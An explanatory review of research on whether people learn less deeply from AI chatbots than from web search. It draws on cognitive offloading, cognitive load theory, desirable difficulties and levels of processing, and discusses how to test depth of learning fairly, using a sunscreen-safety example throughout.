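# Learning from AI chatbots and from search engines: mental effort, engagement and depth of understanding

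## What a chatbot takes over from the person who searches

A search engine finds web pages that match a few typed words and returns a ranked list of links. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, returns a written answer. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and can reply to questions in ordinary language. People use both tools to learn things outside a classroom, such as how to plan meals, why lightning forms, or whether a product is safe. Until recently they mostly used web search for this, and *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) reports that Google still holds over 90% of the search market. Many people now ask chatbots the same questions. Researchers in psychology, education and information science want to know whether these people think less about the material, and whether they learn it less well.

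### One question, two tools

In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students to use either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google to research whether the mineral nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk. The students then wrote a recommendation with reasons.

With web search, the student first has to choose words. "Sunscreen nanoparticles" brings up different pages from "zinc oxide skin absorption", and a beginner may not know the second phrase until the first search has turned it up. The student then uses the titles, addresses and short excerpts on the results page to guess which links are worth opening, such as those from a regulator, a manufacturer, a newspaper or a campaign group. Next, the student reads the pages, which may seem to conflict. The regulator might write that the particles stay on the surface of the skin, and the campaigners that they can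 harm the lungs, when the regulator is writing about creams and the campaigners about sprays, which people can inhale. The student has to notice this difference before writing a conclusion, perhaps that the cream is fine and the spray is best avoided.

With a chatbot, the student types the question as it stands and gets one text within seconds. That text may well already separate creams from sprays and end with advice. The student reads it, perhaps asks about children's skin, and stops. Orchard and Lodoen (2026) draw the same contrast in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, using a headache as the example. A Google search for "headache remedies" returns many pages of possible sources, while a chatbot user asks how to get rid of a headache and receives information that the software has already found, scanned for relevance and summarised.

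| Step | With web search | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the question | Learner picks keywords and revises them | Learner types a full question |
| Finding sources | Search engine ranks, learner chooses | Chatbot |
| Judging sources | Learner | Chatbot, unless the learner asks for sources and opens them |
| Reading | Learner, several pages of uneven quality | Learner, one text |
| Comparing and reconciling | Learner | Chatbot |
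| Reaching a conclusion | Learner | Chatbot proposes, learner accepts or objects |
| Deciding to stop | Learner | Learner |

A chatbot takes over the middle steps of a search, which Mittal and colleagues name as selecting, evaluating and verifying information. They work from an older model of information seeking by the information scientist David Ellis, which has eight stages: starting, chaining (following references from one source to the next), browsing, differentiating between sources, monitoring, extracting, verifying and ending. A chatbot user still starts and ends the search, but many of the stages in between have become optional.

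### Search as learning

The research field called search as learning studies web searching as a way of learning. *The Search as Learning Spaceship* (von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) reviews the field and points out that the web is badly suited to this purpose. Few pages follow any principle of teaching, and search engines rank by relevance, popularity and advertising value, so learners have to steer themselves. The paper gives the example of Louise, an invented 14-year-old with homework on thunderstorms. Her first click leads to storm footage with dramatic music. She adds the word "friction" to her search, watches two explanatory videos and takes notes, skips one text page, reads another because the site's name sounds familiar, and decides she has enough.

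In a 2018 study by Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues, searchers who spent more time on pages tended to learn more, but those who opened more pages did not. *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* logged 468 online workers, each of whom searched on one of eleven topics, from carpenter bees to HIV, and answered true-or-false questions before and after. Average scores rose from 41% to 59%. A typical session lasted five minutes and included two queries and five pages. The researchers compared each behaviour with knowledge gain using the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. Total active time on the pages correlated with gain at r = 0.24, and the longest time on any one page at 0.31. The correlation was 0.05 for the number of queries and −0.02 for both the number of pages and the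 length of the session.

*Assessing Learning Outcomes in Web Search* (Collins-Thompson, Rieh and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in a laboratory study of 42 people preparing imaginary term papers on oil spills and on government data. Time per document correlated with the quality of later written answers at 0.39 and 0.44. The evidence on queries is weaker. In Yu and colleagues' data, query complexity correlated with learning gain at 0.10 at most, although summaries of the field report that people who write more complex queries learn more.

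These correlations are modest (an r of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people), and they do not show that reading time caused the learning. A keen student reads longer and would also do better on the test for other reasons. Collins-Thompson and colleagues found that the length of written answers correlated with scores at 0.75 and 0.90, which suggests that diligence alone could increase both reading time and scores.

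Random assignment deals with this problem. If people are randomly assigned to a chatbot or a search engine, interest, diligence and prior knowledge should be about equal in both groups, so a difference in results that is too large to be due to chance must come from the tool. The correlational studies did not randomly assign how long people read, but Stadler and colleagues randomly assigned their students to a tool, as did Mittal and colleagues in an eight-day experiment on nutrition.

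### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind. Its examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder.

Offloading usually helps with the task at hand but often makes later recall worse. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, showed both effects in one set-up. Students copied a model arrangement of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet into another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures at once or offload by repeatedly looking back at the model. For half of the students, the model window opened only after a two-second delay. These students looked back less and worked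 more slowly, but they remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test at the end. A later review, *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), adds that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

Web search is already a form of offloading, because people who trust it tend to remember where to find a fact rather than the fact itself. According to Mittal and colleagues, LLMs also let people offload synthesis, comprehension and reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses a separate term, "cognitive surrender", for the extreme case in which someone adopts the machine's output as their own answer with hardly any scrutiny. A pupil who uses a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still has to work out how to solve the problem, whereas one who pastes the whole problem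 into a chatbot may do none of the thinking.

Research on calculators is somewhat reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills, but it leaves open whether LLMs will follow the same pattern. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful rule so far, which is that offloading is not harmful in itself and its effect depends on whether the work handed over is the work the task is meant to train. If the sunscreen student only wants to buy the right bottle before the weekend, they lose nothing of value by using the chatbot. But if they want to be able to explain the evidence to someone else, they miss the practice they needed in weighing the regulator's claims against the campaigners'.

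### The worry as an argument

Much of the appeal of chatbots, writes Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, is that people can ask a question, "get a polished synthesis and move on". Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, turn the worry behind this remark into a theory. People who learn from an LLM's summary risk shallower knowledge even when the summary and the links contain the same core facts, because the summary keeps them from discovering and combining the sources themselves. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

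1. The chatbot does the selecting, comparing and combining.
2. The learner therefore makes less effort.
3. Some of the effort removed is the kind that produces learning.
4. The learner does not spend the saved effort on the material in another way.
5. So the learner ends with shallower knowledge.

Each step of this argument can fail. A chatbot can take over the work of comparing sources only from people who would otherwise have done it. The searchers Yu and colleagues logged spent just under two minutes actively reading, spread over about five pages, and a student who opens the top result and copies its conclusion does little comparing that a chatbot could take over. Premise 1 is also false for anyone who asks the chatbot for its sources and checks the answer against them.

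Premise 2 would be false if wording questions, reading long replies and checking them took as much effort as searching. *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint of this. Participants informed themselves about debated topics such as school uniforms, and chatbot users spent 479 seconds on average, against 329 for search engine users. But time is a poor measure of effort, and the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had held people's interest or merely given them more to read.

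Much of the effort of searching the web is wasted on things like dead links and pages that repeat one another. Researchers who study cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory (the small store that holds what a person is thinking about), distinguish this wasted effort from the effort of connecting ideas. If chatbots remove only the wasted effort, premise 3 is false and learners should benefit.

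Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. Offloading can free working memory, which a learner could use to ask harder questions or to test themselves. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cautions that a lower load does not by itself lead to deeper engagement, but experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that it can. Students placed pictures on a grid to match a model. In the third experiment, some were forced to look back at the model as much as possible but were told that a memory test would follow, and they avoided almost all of the memory loss that offloading otherwise caused. In the second experiment, students chose how much to offload, and those who offloaded more remembered less even when they knew about the test. The task was also much simpler than understanding toxicology, so these results may not apply to that kind of learning.

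The conclusion needs its own test because it could be false even if all four premises were true. A clear, well-ordered answer might teach more than five muddled pages, which would make up for the learner not comparing pages. If chatbot users can explain and apply what they learned as well as searchers can when neither group has its tool, the worry is unfounded, whichever step in the argument is wrong.

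### Reading the experiments

Two numbers recur in this research. The effect size known as Cohen's d states how far apart two groups are, measured against the ordinary spread of scores:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of 5 points gives d = 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big if the tools really made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Because the same difference gives a lower p-value in a larger sample, significance alone doesn't show whether a difference is large or small.

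In the study of debated topics, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues counted the new arguments that 194 participants could list afterwards. The average was 2.77 with the chatbot and 2.58 with the search engine (d = 0.09). If the tools were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time (p = 0.55). This non-significant result does not prove that the tools are equal, because the margin of error runs from an advantage of about 0.4 arguments for the search engine to one of about 0.8 for the chatbot. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a moderate effect, and a study of this size would miss a true effect of d = 0.2 about four times in five. The result is therefore evidence against a moderate loss from using the chatbot on this measure, but a small loss remains possible. To show that two tools are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to say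 beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole margin of error lies within it.

It also matters which chatbot and which search engine people used, because the two tools are merging. Google now puts AI Overviews, summaries written by an LLM, above most of its results, where they draw readers away from the links, and chatbots can search the web and cite pages. Even before ChatGPT's release, von Hoyer and colleagues warned that direct answers on results pages might end a learner's search too soon. Mittal and colleagues had their Google users add "-ai" to every query, which removes the summary, and checked screenshots to make sure. Their participants therefore used a different version of Google from the one most people see today. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues built their own search page and their own chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Stadler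 and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. All three experiments compare a chatbot with a search engine, but each used a different pair.

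## Cognitive load theory: when less effort helps and when it hurts

The worry about chatbots depends on the claim that some of the effort they remove is the kind that produces learning. Researchers who examine this claim usually start from cognitive load theory, which the Australian educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to work out how teachers should present new material. He built much of the theory on the finding that beginners often learn more when a teacher takes work away from them. Popular articles, however, often simplify the research to the lesson that mental effort is good for learners. AIhub's *How does AI affect how we learn?* (2025) warns that students who use AI poorly lose their "mental workout". ASCD's *When Are AI Shortcuts Bad for Student Writing?* (2026) reports on three studies which suggest that AI could be bad for learning because it reduces cognitive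 load.

### Working memory and schemas

People think with working memory, which holds only a few new items and loses them within seconds. If a person has to relate the items to each other, the limit may be as low as two or three. Long-term memory has no known limit and stores knowledge as schemas, organised patterns that a person can recall as a single item.

Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, illustrate this with the word "characteristics". A fluent reader recognises it at once as a single item, while someone just learning to read English has to work through fifteen letters. They also cite the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who attributed strong chess players' skill to their memory of board positions and the best move for each. On this theory, the aim of teaching is to build schemas in long-term memory, but all new material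 has to pass through working memory first.

### Counting what a learner must hold together

How much working memory something takes up depends on its element interactivity, the number of things a learner has to hold in mind together to understand it. A chemistry student can learn that Cu stands for copper without thinking about the symbol for sodium. Learning the whole periodic table is hard because there are so many symbols, but each one puts little load on working memory. The parts of an equation, by contrast, make sense only together. In *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) count 28 elements for a novice solving a/b = c for a. These include the symbols, each step (multiply the left side by b, do the same on the right, cancel) and the reasons for the steps. For an expert who knows the procedure by heart, they count one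 element.

The same method gives a rough count for the sunscreen question. Suppose the answer is that a cream with mineral nanoparticles is fine and a spray is best avoided. To understand why, a novice has to connect the following points:

1. The sunscreen contains grains of zinc oxide or titanium dioxide.
2. "Nano" means that the grains are extremely small.
3. Very small grains might get into places that larger ones cannot.
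4. They can do harm only if they reach living tissue.
5. One way in is through the skin.
6. The outer layer of the skin is dead and keeps nearly all the grains out.
7. Another way in is through the lungs.
8. The lungs have no such layer.
9. A cream holds the grains in a paste, so nobody breathes them in.
10. A spray puts them into the air.
11. The regulator is writing about creams.
12. The campaigners are writing about sprays.

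A chemist who handles fine powders already knows that they do little harm on the skin but can be dangerous in the air. That knowledge is a single schema covering the first ten points. The chemist only has to add which product each page is about, which leaves 3 items to keep in mind instead of 12.

Someone else could easily split or merge these points, and published counts are no more reliable. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *The Worked Example Effect, the Generation Effect, and Element Interactivity*, count about 9 elements in x + 5 = 8, while the 2023 paper counts 15 in 3x = 9, which is about as hard. The 2023 paper also counts 4 elements in memorising the area of a parallelogram but only 1 in memorising a much longer trigonometry formula, on the grounds that a student can memorise its parts separately. Chen, Paas and Sweller accept that the counts are estimates and recommend relying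 only on very large differences. They also acknowledge that most of the worked-out counts are for subjects like mathematics. One of the few for ordinary prose is a count of at least 16 for a paragraph about a rare genetic disorder.

### Three kinds of load

Intrinsic load depends on the material and on what the learner already knows. In the sunscreen example, it is 12 elements for the novice and 3 for the chemist, and it changes only if the learner gains knowledge or sets out to learn something else. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, for instance when a diagram is on one page and its explanation on another. Germane load is the effort of connecting and organising the material, which builds schemas.

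Stadler, Bannert and Sailer applied these categories to web search before they ran their sunscreen experiment. They classed separating relevant from irrelevant information as extraneous load, combining information from several sources as germane load, and dealing with websites that explain things in a roundabout way as intrinsic load. Sweller's definition would make this last item extraneous, because a clearer page could present the same content. Specialists can therefore disagree about how to classify a step in a search.

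| Step in the search | Likely kind of load | Case for another label |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and revising keywords | Extraneous | Germane if the phrase "skin absorption" shows the student what the question turns on |
| Picking links from the results | Extraneous | Germane for a student who is learning which sources to trust |
| Getting past adverts, dead links and repetition | Extraneous | None |
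| Judging who wrote a page and why | Germane | Extraneous if the student only wants the facts |
| Reading an explanation | Intrinsic | Partly extraneous if the page is badly written |
| Comparing pages that conflict | Germane | Extraneous if a better text would have removed the conflict |
| Reaching a conclusion | Germane | Extraneous for someone who only needs to pick a bottle |

Comparing the conflicting pages is the hardest step to classify. The student switches between the regulator's page and the campaigners' page, holding a claim from one in mind while looking for its counterpart on the other. Cognitive load researchers call this split attention and treat it as a standard case of extraneous load. But the student also learns from the comparison that creams and sprays carry different risks, which is the main thing to understand about the subject.

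De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, illustrates the same problem with a graph and a formula that contain the same information. A designer could remove one as redundant, but students who translate between the two may gain deeper knowledge. De Jong also quotes Paas and colleagues (2004) on a case similar to that of chatbots. They warn that turning a set of linked pages into one continuous text reduces extraneous load but may also disrupt the comparing and elaborating that readers learn from.

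### Two opposite predictions

If searching is mostly extraneous load, a chatbot should help. The best-known evidence that reducing such load helps people learn is the worked-example effect, which Sweller and Graham Cooper reported in 1985. Novices in algebra learned more from studying solved problems than from solving the problems themselves. A novice solving a problem has to keep the goal in mind, think of possible moves and remember which ones have failed, which leaves little working memory for noticing how this type of problem works.

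Integrated texts help novices for a similar reason. In a geometry example, Chen, Paas and Sweller count about 8 elements when the solution is beside the diagram and 2 when it is written into the diagram, because the student no longer has to search for each angle. Repetition also hinders learning. In 1991 Paul Chandler and Sweller found that students learned more from a diagram of blood flow alone than from the same diagram with a text that repeated it. A chatbot that answers the sunscreen question shows the student a solved problem, puts the two sides' claims into one text and leaves out the repetition. On this evidence, it should be a good teacher for a beginner.

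If searching is mostly germane load, a chatbot should hurt learning. The evidence comes from the variability effect. In 1994 Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer gave students geometry problems that were either similar or varied. Students who studied varied worked examples were better able to apply what they learned to new problems, because comparing different cases shows which features matter. Sweller and colleagues explain that variety raises the load, so it helps only when the learner has working memory to spare. Students who had to solve the problems unaided had none, and variety did not help them. Reading five different accounts of sunscreen may help in the same way, if finding the pages has not worn the reader out.

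Under cognitive load theory, people learn less if they spend less working memory on the material itself, so we can't tell from total effort alone which of the two predictions is right. In a made-up example, a searcher spends 9 units of effort, 5 on finding and sifting pages and 4 on the subject, while a chatbot user spends 6, a third less. If the chatbot user spends 1 unit on using the tool and 5 on the subject, they should learn more than the searcher. If they spend 4 on wording questions and skimming long replies, and only 2 on the subject, they should learn less.

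Stadler, Bannert and Sailer expected ChatGPT to lower all three kinds of load but did not predict which group would argue better. They reasoned that a simpler task might improve students' understanding, but that less germane load might mean students processed the content less thoroughly.

### The dispute over germane load

Cognitive load theory may be impossible to test if it can predict both better and worse learning from chatbots. If chatbot users learn less, a researcher can conclude that the chatbot removed germane load, and if they learn more, that it removed extraneous load. De Jong criticized the theory in general on these grounds, arguing that because one kind of load is good and another bad, "every outcome fits within the theory post-hoc".

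De Jong gives examples of researchers inferring the type of load from learning results. When varied practice led to both higher load and better results, Sweller and his co-authors concluded that the extra load must have been germane. But in a 1998 study of people learning to find faults in a distillery system, varied practice improved results without any rise in reported load. In a 2007 study, Andrew Stull and Richard Mayer found that students who drew their own diagrams to organise a biology text learned less than students who received finished ones. They concluded that drawing had caused extraneous load, although they had not measured it. De Jong suggests that the drawing may have been useful work that was simply too demanding. Whether load counts as germane or extraneous can also depend on the learner and the goal, since an explanation that helps a novice can hinder an expert.

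Sweller and colleagues have since redefined germane load. In their 1998 version of the theory, germane load was a load in its own right and took up the room that extraneous load left free. Total load should then have stayed the same when a designer removed extraneous load, but in many experiments it fell. The 2019 version therefore has only two loads that add up:

total load = intrinsic load + extraneous load

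Germane load is now the working memory that a learner devotes to dealing with intrinsic load. It adds nothing to the total.

This fixes the arithmetic and makes the question about chatbots more precise. A researcher now has to decide whether comparing sources is part of what the student set out to learn. If it is, a chatbot that does the comparing takes away part of the material. If it is not, the chatbot removes extraneous load. Maier and colleagues give a similar rule for offloading in general.

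De Jong's criticism still applies to anyone who labels the load after seeing the test scores. Researchers can avoid it by setting the goal and counting the elements beforehand, though the counts are too rough for precise predictions. They can also try to measure each kind of load with questionnaires, but de Jong doubts that students can tell the three kinds apart.

### When difficulty helps

Memory researchers have found much evidence that some kinds of effort help people learn. In the generation effect, people remember something better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed this in 1978 with pairs of words. Some participants read a complete pair, such as "hot" and "cold", while others saw "hot", the rule "opposite" and the letter "c", and had to produce "cold". According to a review by Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, the effect also appears when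 people fill in a missing word in a sentence or work out a multiplication instead of reading the answer.

Retrieval practice means recalling what one has learned without looking at it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students learn short prose passages on scientific topics. One group studied a passage for four periods. Another studied it for one period and spent the other three writing down as much as they could remember, without feedback. The researchers tested some students in each group after five minutes and others after a week.

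| | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Four periods of study | 83% | 40% |
| One period of study, three of recall | 71% | 61% |

A teacher who tested the class straight away would have concluded that rereading was the better method. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls conditions like these desirable difficulties, because they make practice harder but improve later memory. Other examples are spreading study over several days and mixing different kinds of problem. Bjork adds that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) applies both this research and cognitive load theory to AI help, and treats the two as complementary.

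These findings give only limited support for search engines over chatbots. In the experiments, one group produced or recalled the material while the other read it, but searchers and chatbot users both spend most of their time reading. Searchers do produce more, such as keywords, comparisons and conclusions, but neither tool requires users to recall facts without looking at the page. Not every difficulty is desirable for learning, either, since getting past a dead link gives a student no practice in remembering or explaining anything about sunscreen.

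### Novices, experts and complex material

The worked-example effect and the generation effect seem to contradict each other, since one favours reading the answer and the other favours producing it. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) proposed that the right method depends on how complex the material is, and tested this in two geometry experiments. Students learned simple formulas, such as the one for the area of a parallelogram, and how to use formulas to solve problems, such as finding the area of a shape made up of a rhombus and a trapezium. By the later counts, the formula has about 4 interacting elements and the problem about 25.

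In the first experiment, novices did better with the formulas when they produced the answer and better with the problems when they studied worked examples. In the second experiment, the students already knew more geometry, and producing the answer worked better for both. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016), in *Relations between the worked example and generation effects*, used both immediate and delayed tests and again concluded that the generation effect, the benefit of producing the answer, depends on the material being simple.

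The difference between the novices and the more advanced students is an example of the expertise reversal effect. Help that benefits novices becomes less useful as they learn more and can eventually do harm. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* (Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2017) reviews more than a dozen experiments that show it. Technical apprentices learning about relay circuits did better with worked examples at first, but after more training they did better exploring the circuits themselves. Readers new to Shakespeare learned more when modern English explanations were placed between the lines of a play, while Shakespeare experts did better with the explanations in footnotes.

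Element interactivity can explain both patterns. Experts treat many elements as one, so a problem that is complex for a beginner is simple for them. An expert who is given a full explanation still has to read it and match it against what they already know, which adds load. The proposed rule is therefore to give guidance when the material has many interacting elements for the learner, and to make the learner produce the answer when it has few.

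The rule has good support for generating answers in geometry, although Sweller and close colleagues ran the main tests. The support is weaker for retrieval practice. The researcher Andy Matuschak summarises three experiments from 2015 by Wayne Leahy, José Hanham and Sweller, in which students learned complex material either by practising recall or by studying more worked examples. The worked-example group did better in the first two experiments, but those tested students immediately, and rereading also did better on immediate tests in Roediger and Karpicke's study. In the third experiment, which tested students after a week, the recall group did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

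Roediger and Karpicke's passages are also hard to reconcile with the rule. They scored each passage as 30 separate ideas. If every idea counts as an element, as in the count for the genetic disorder, the passages were complex and recalling them should have worked poorly, but it worked well. A defender of the rule could answer that a reader can learn most facts about the sun or sea otters one at a time. That may be true, but it again makes a passage's complexity depend heavily on who counts the elements.

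### What the rule predicts for chatbots

By this rule, the chatbot is better for a novice with a complex question. The students in the sunscreen experiment were novices, because the researchers had excluded anyone studying medicine, pharmacy or biology. A single text that already separates creams from sprays should leave them more working memory to connect the twelve points. A chemist reading the same text would have to get through ten familiar points to find the two new ones, and might do better with the original pages.

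For simple facts, such as the names of the two minerals, the prediction is less favorable to both tools. Both give the answer before the learner has tried to produce it, so people should remember the names better if they guess or recall them first. The best use of a chatbot should also change over time. A student who needs full explanations in the first week of a course should need fewer by the fourth, and should eventually start writing explanations instead of reading them.

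One reason to doubt the prediction that novices will benefit from chatbots is that searching may never overload them. De Jong points out that many experiments on cognitive load last only a few minutes and prevent people from taking notes or going back. Someone searching at home can reread confusing pages, write down the main claims and deal with one page at a time. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer thought their task was unlikely to be too difficult for educated adults. If searchers already have working memory to spare, the extra capacity a chatbot frees up may not help them.

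The other reason is that a chatbot's answer only partly resembles a worked example. A worked example shows every step, and students in experiments usually study it knowing that similar problems will follow. Even so, Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that worked examples do not force students to study them carefully, so some teachers leave the last steps for the learner to complete. A chatbot may give the conclusion with few of the steps, and someone who only wanted the conclusion has little reason to read on.

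The fairest test of the prediction would therefore use novices who have a complex question and read the chatbot's explanation carefully. If they still understood the subject less well than people who had searched, that would be evidence that comparing pages had taught the searchers something and should not have been called extraneous work.

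## What depth of learning means and how to test it fairly

Depth of learning is how far a person can explain, connect and apply what they learned, beyond repeating it. For example, someone who has read that sunscreen creams are safer than sprays shows deeper learning if they can explain why, or give sensible advice about a product they haven't read about, than if they can only repeat the fact. Psychologists also use "deep" to describe a way of studying, and teachers use it to describe a type of test question. An experiment on chatbots can find a difference in one of these senses but not in the others.

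### Deep and shallow processing

The psychological sense of depth comes from Craik and Lockhart's *Levels of Processing* (1972). They proposed that a memory is a by-product of how a person analyses what they perceive, whereas most researchers at the time pictured memory as a set of stores, with items passing from short-term to long-term. In their account, noticing the shape of a word's letters is shallow processing, thinking about its meaning is deep, and deeper analysis produces longer-lasting memories. They added that repeating the same analysis, such as saying a phone number over and over to keep it in mind, does not improve later memory.

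*Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory* (Craik and Tulving, 1975) reports ten experiments that tested the idea. In most of them, students believed they were taking a test of perception and reaction speed. They heard or read a question, saw a word for a fraction of a second and answered yes or no. The questions asked about the word's lettering, whether it rhymed with another word, or whether it fitted into a sentence. A surprise memory test followed. In the second experiment, 24 students had to pick out the 60 words they had seen from a list of 180. Of the words they had answered yes to, they recognised 15% after a question about lettering and 81% after a question about a sentence. Of the words they had answered no to, they recognised 19% and 49%. Other students, who had to recall the words without a list, also remembered the most words after sentence questions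 and the fewest after lettering questions.

Sentence questions also took longer to answer, so time alone might have explained the result. Craik and Tulving therefore devised a slow but shallow task, in which students checked whether a word matched a pattern of consonants and vowels, such as CCVVC for "brain". This took 1.7 seconds, twice as long as the sentence task, yet students later recognised only 57% of these words, compared with 82% of those from the sentence task. Students who knew they would earn six cents for each word they recognised from the questions about lettering also did hardly better on those words than students who earned one cent.

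A searcher who spends five minutes scanning titles may therefore process the subject less deeply than a chatbot user who spends one minute asking why sprays differ from creams.

Craik and Tulving acknowledged a weakness in their own theory, which is that researchers can too easily call anything well remembered "deeply processed". They had hoped to use decision time as an independent sign of depth, but the consonant task ruled that out. They came to prefer the word "elaboration", because people recalled more words from detailed sentences than from simple ones, even though both required them to think about meaning. De Jong's objection to cognitive load theory, that researchers label the load after seeing the scores, also applies to depth.

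### The match between study and test

In 1977 Donald Morris, John Bransford and Jeffery Franks showed that the best way to study depends on the test. According to the course notes *Psy 342 Learning & Memory*, the researchers read out 32 sentences, each with a gap. Some listeners judged whether a word such as "train" made sense in the gap, and others judged whether a word such as "eagle" rhymed with "legal". Those who had thought about meaning did better on an ordinary recognition test, but those who had thought about sound did better on a test that asked for words that rhymed with the ones they had heard. The researchers called this transfer-appropriate processing, meaning that study works best when it uses the kind of thinking the test will require.

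Even the advantage of producing an answer over reading it can reverse. The psychologist Larry Jacoby had people read a word alone, read it beside a related word, or produce it from the related word. When they later had to recognise the words, they did best on those they had produced. The retrospective *Larry Jacoby* recounts that the order reversed when the test was to identify words on sight, with people identifying 82% of the words they had read alone, 67% of those they had produced and 60% of new words. Roediger (2008) surveyed 120 years of such findings in *Relativity of remembering* and concluded that no general law of memory holds across all kinds of people, materials, study conditions and tests.

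A researcher can therefore favour one tool without meaning to, by writing a test that resembles what its users have just done. A quiz based on a single summary favours chatbot users, who have just read one, while searchers have the advantage if the test asks which kinds of organisation disagree and why. The only way to avoid this is to base the test on what the learner will use the knowledge for. Someone who will have to choose between two bottles in a shop needs a test that resembles that choice.

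### Remembering a text and understanding its subject

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished between two things that readers take away from a text, which he called the textbase and the situation model. The textbase consists of the text's statements and how they follow from each other. The situation model is a picture of the subject that the reader builds by combining the text with what they already know. After reading an article on sunscreen, someone with a good textbase can summarize it accurately, while someone with a good situation model can picture fine particles hanging in the air of a bathroom after someone has sprayed sunscreen there, even if the article never described a bathroom.

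A clearer text doesn't always improve both memory and understanding. In 1996 Danielle McNamara, Kintsch and two colleagues gave school pupils texts about heart disease that either spelled out every connection or left gaps. Pupils who knew little about the subject learned more from the full text. Pupils who knew more remembered the full text better, but the text with gaps left them better able to answer questions that required a situation model, presumably because they had to fill the gaps themselves. A chatbot's answer usually spells out the connections, while a set of web pages leaves many gaps. People who learn from a chatbot could therefore write better summaries but, at least if they have some background, understand the subject less well.

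Test designers have their own scale of depth. In 1956, a committee led by the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom sorted teaching aims into six levels. A 2001 revision gave the levels the names most teachers now use.

| Level | A question about sunscreen |
|---|---|
| Remember | Which two minerals do these sunscreens contain? |
| Understand | Why is a spray riskier than a cream? |
| Apply | Is a mineral powder that people brush on the face a good idea? |
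| Analyse | Which of the campaigners' claims does the regulator actually dispute? |
| Evaluate | How far should a study paid for by a manufacturer count? |
| Create | Write a warning label for the spray. |

The scale is useful for checking that a test requires more than recalling facts, but a question's wording alone does not determine its level. Someone who read "sprays are riskier because people can breathe them in" in a chatbot's answer can answer the "understand" question from memory, while a searcher who pieced the point together from two pages has to explain it. Both might write the same answer and get the same mark. The question about the powder distinguishes them better, as long as neither has read about powders.

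### Learning and performance

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as maintaining knowledge over weeks, months or years, and transfer as the ability to use it in situations unlike the training.

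Learning can be greater or less than performance suggests. In a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, one group of rats wandered through a maze for ten days without a reward and kept making mistakes. When food appeared at the end on the eleventh day, their errors soon fell to the level of rats that had been getting food all along. They had been learning the maze, though their performance had shown almost no sign of it. The opposite is common in people, who often perform better while practicing without desirable difficulties but retain less afterward. Soderstrom and Bjork add that learners tend to take good performance during practice as a sign that they have learned, and so prefer the less effective method.

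An AI tool widens this gap because it can contribute directly to the performance. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot about sunscreen and, with the answer on his screen, writes a well-organized essay that covers skin, lungs and coral reefs. Ana uses a search engine and writes a clumsier essay that leaves out the reefs. Their teacher gives Ben eight out of ten and Ana six, but Ben's mark reflects the chatbot's contribution as well as his own. A week later, with screens off, the teacher asks them about the brush-on powder. Ana remembers that sprays are a problem because people inhale the particles, so she advises against the powder. Ben remembers that creams are fine and sprays are not, but he doesn't know whether the powder is safe to use.

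Ana did not necessarily learn more. She might have copied her essay from the first page she opened. A researcher who looked only at the essays could not tell whether she had learned the material or copied it, so any test of learning has to be given after the tool is taken away.

### What the usual measures miss

Experiments on chatbots and search engines use a handful of measures, and each is blind to something.

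| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How much people feel they learned | Easy reading can feel like learning |
| Length and facts in written advice | How much a person can and will write down | Someone may know more than they bother to write |
| Number of arguments | Breadth | Whether the person sees how the arguments connect |
| Quiz | Facts that the researcher chose beforehand | Anything else the person learned, and lucky guesses |
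| Delayed recall | What lasts without the tool | Recited facts can pass for understanding |
| Transfer task | Use of knowledge on a new case | Gains in plain facts, and help from earlier knowledge |
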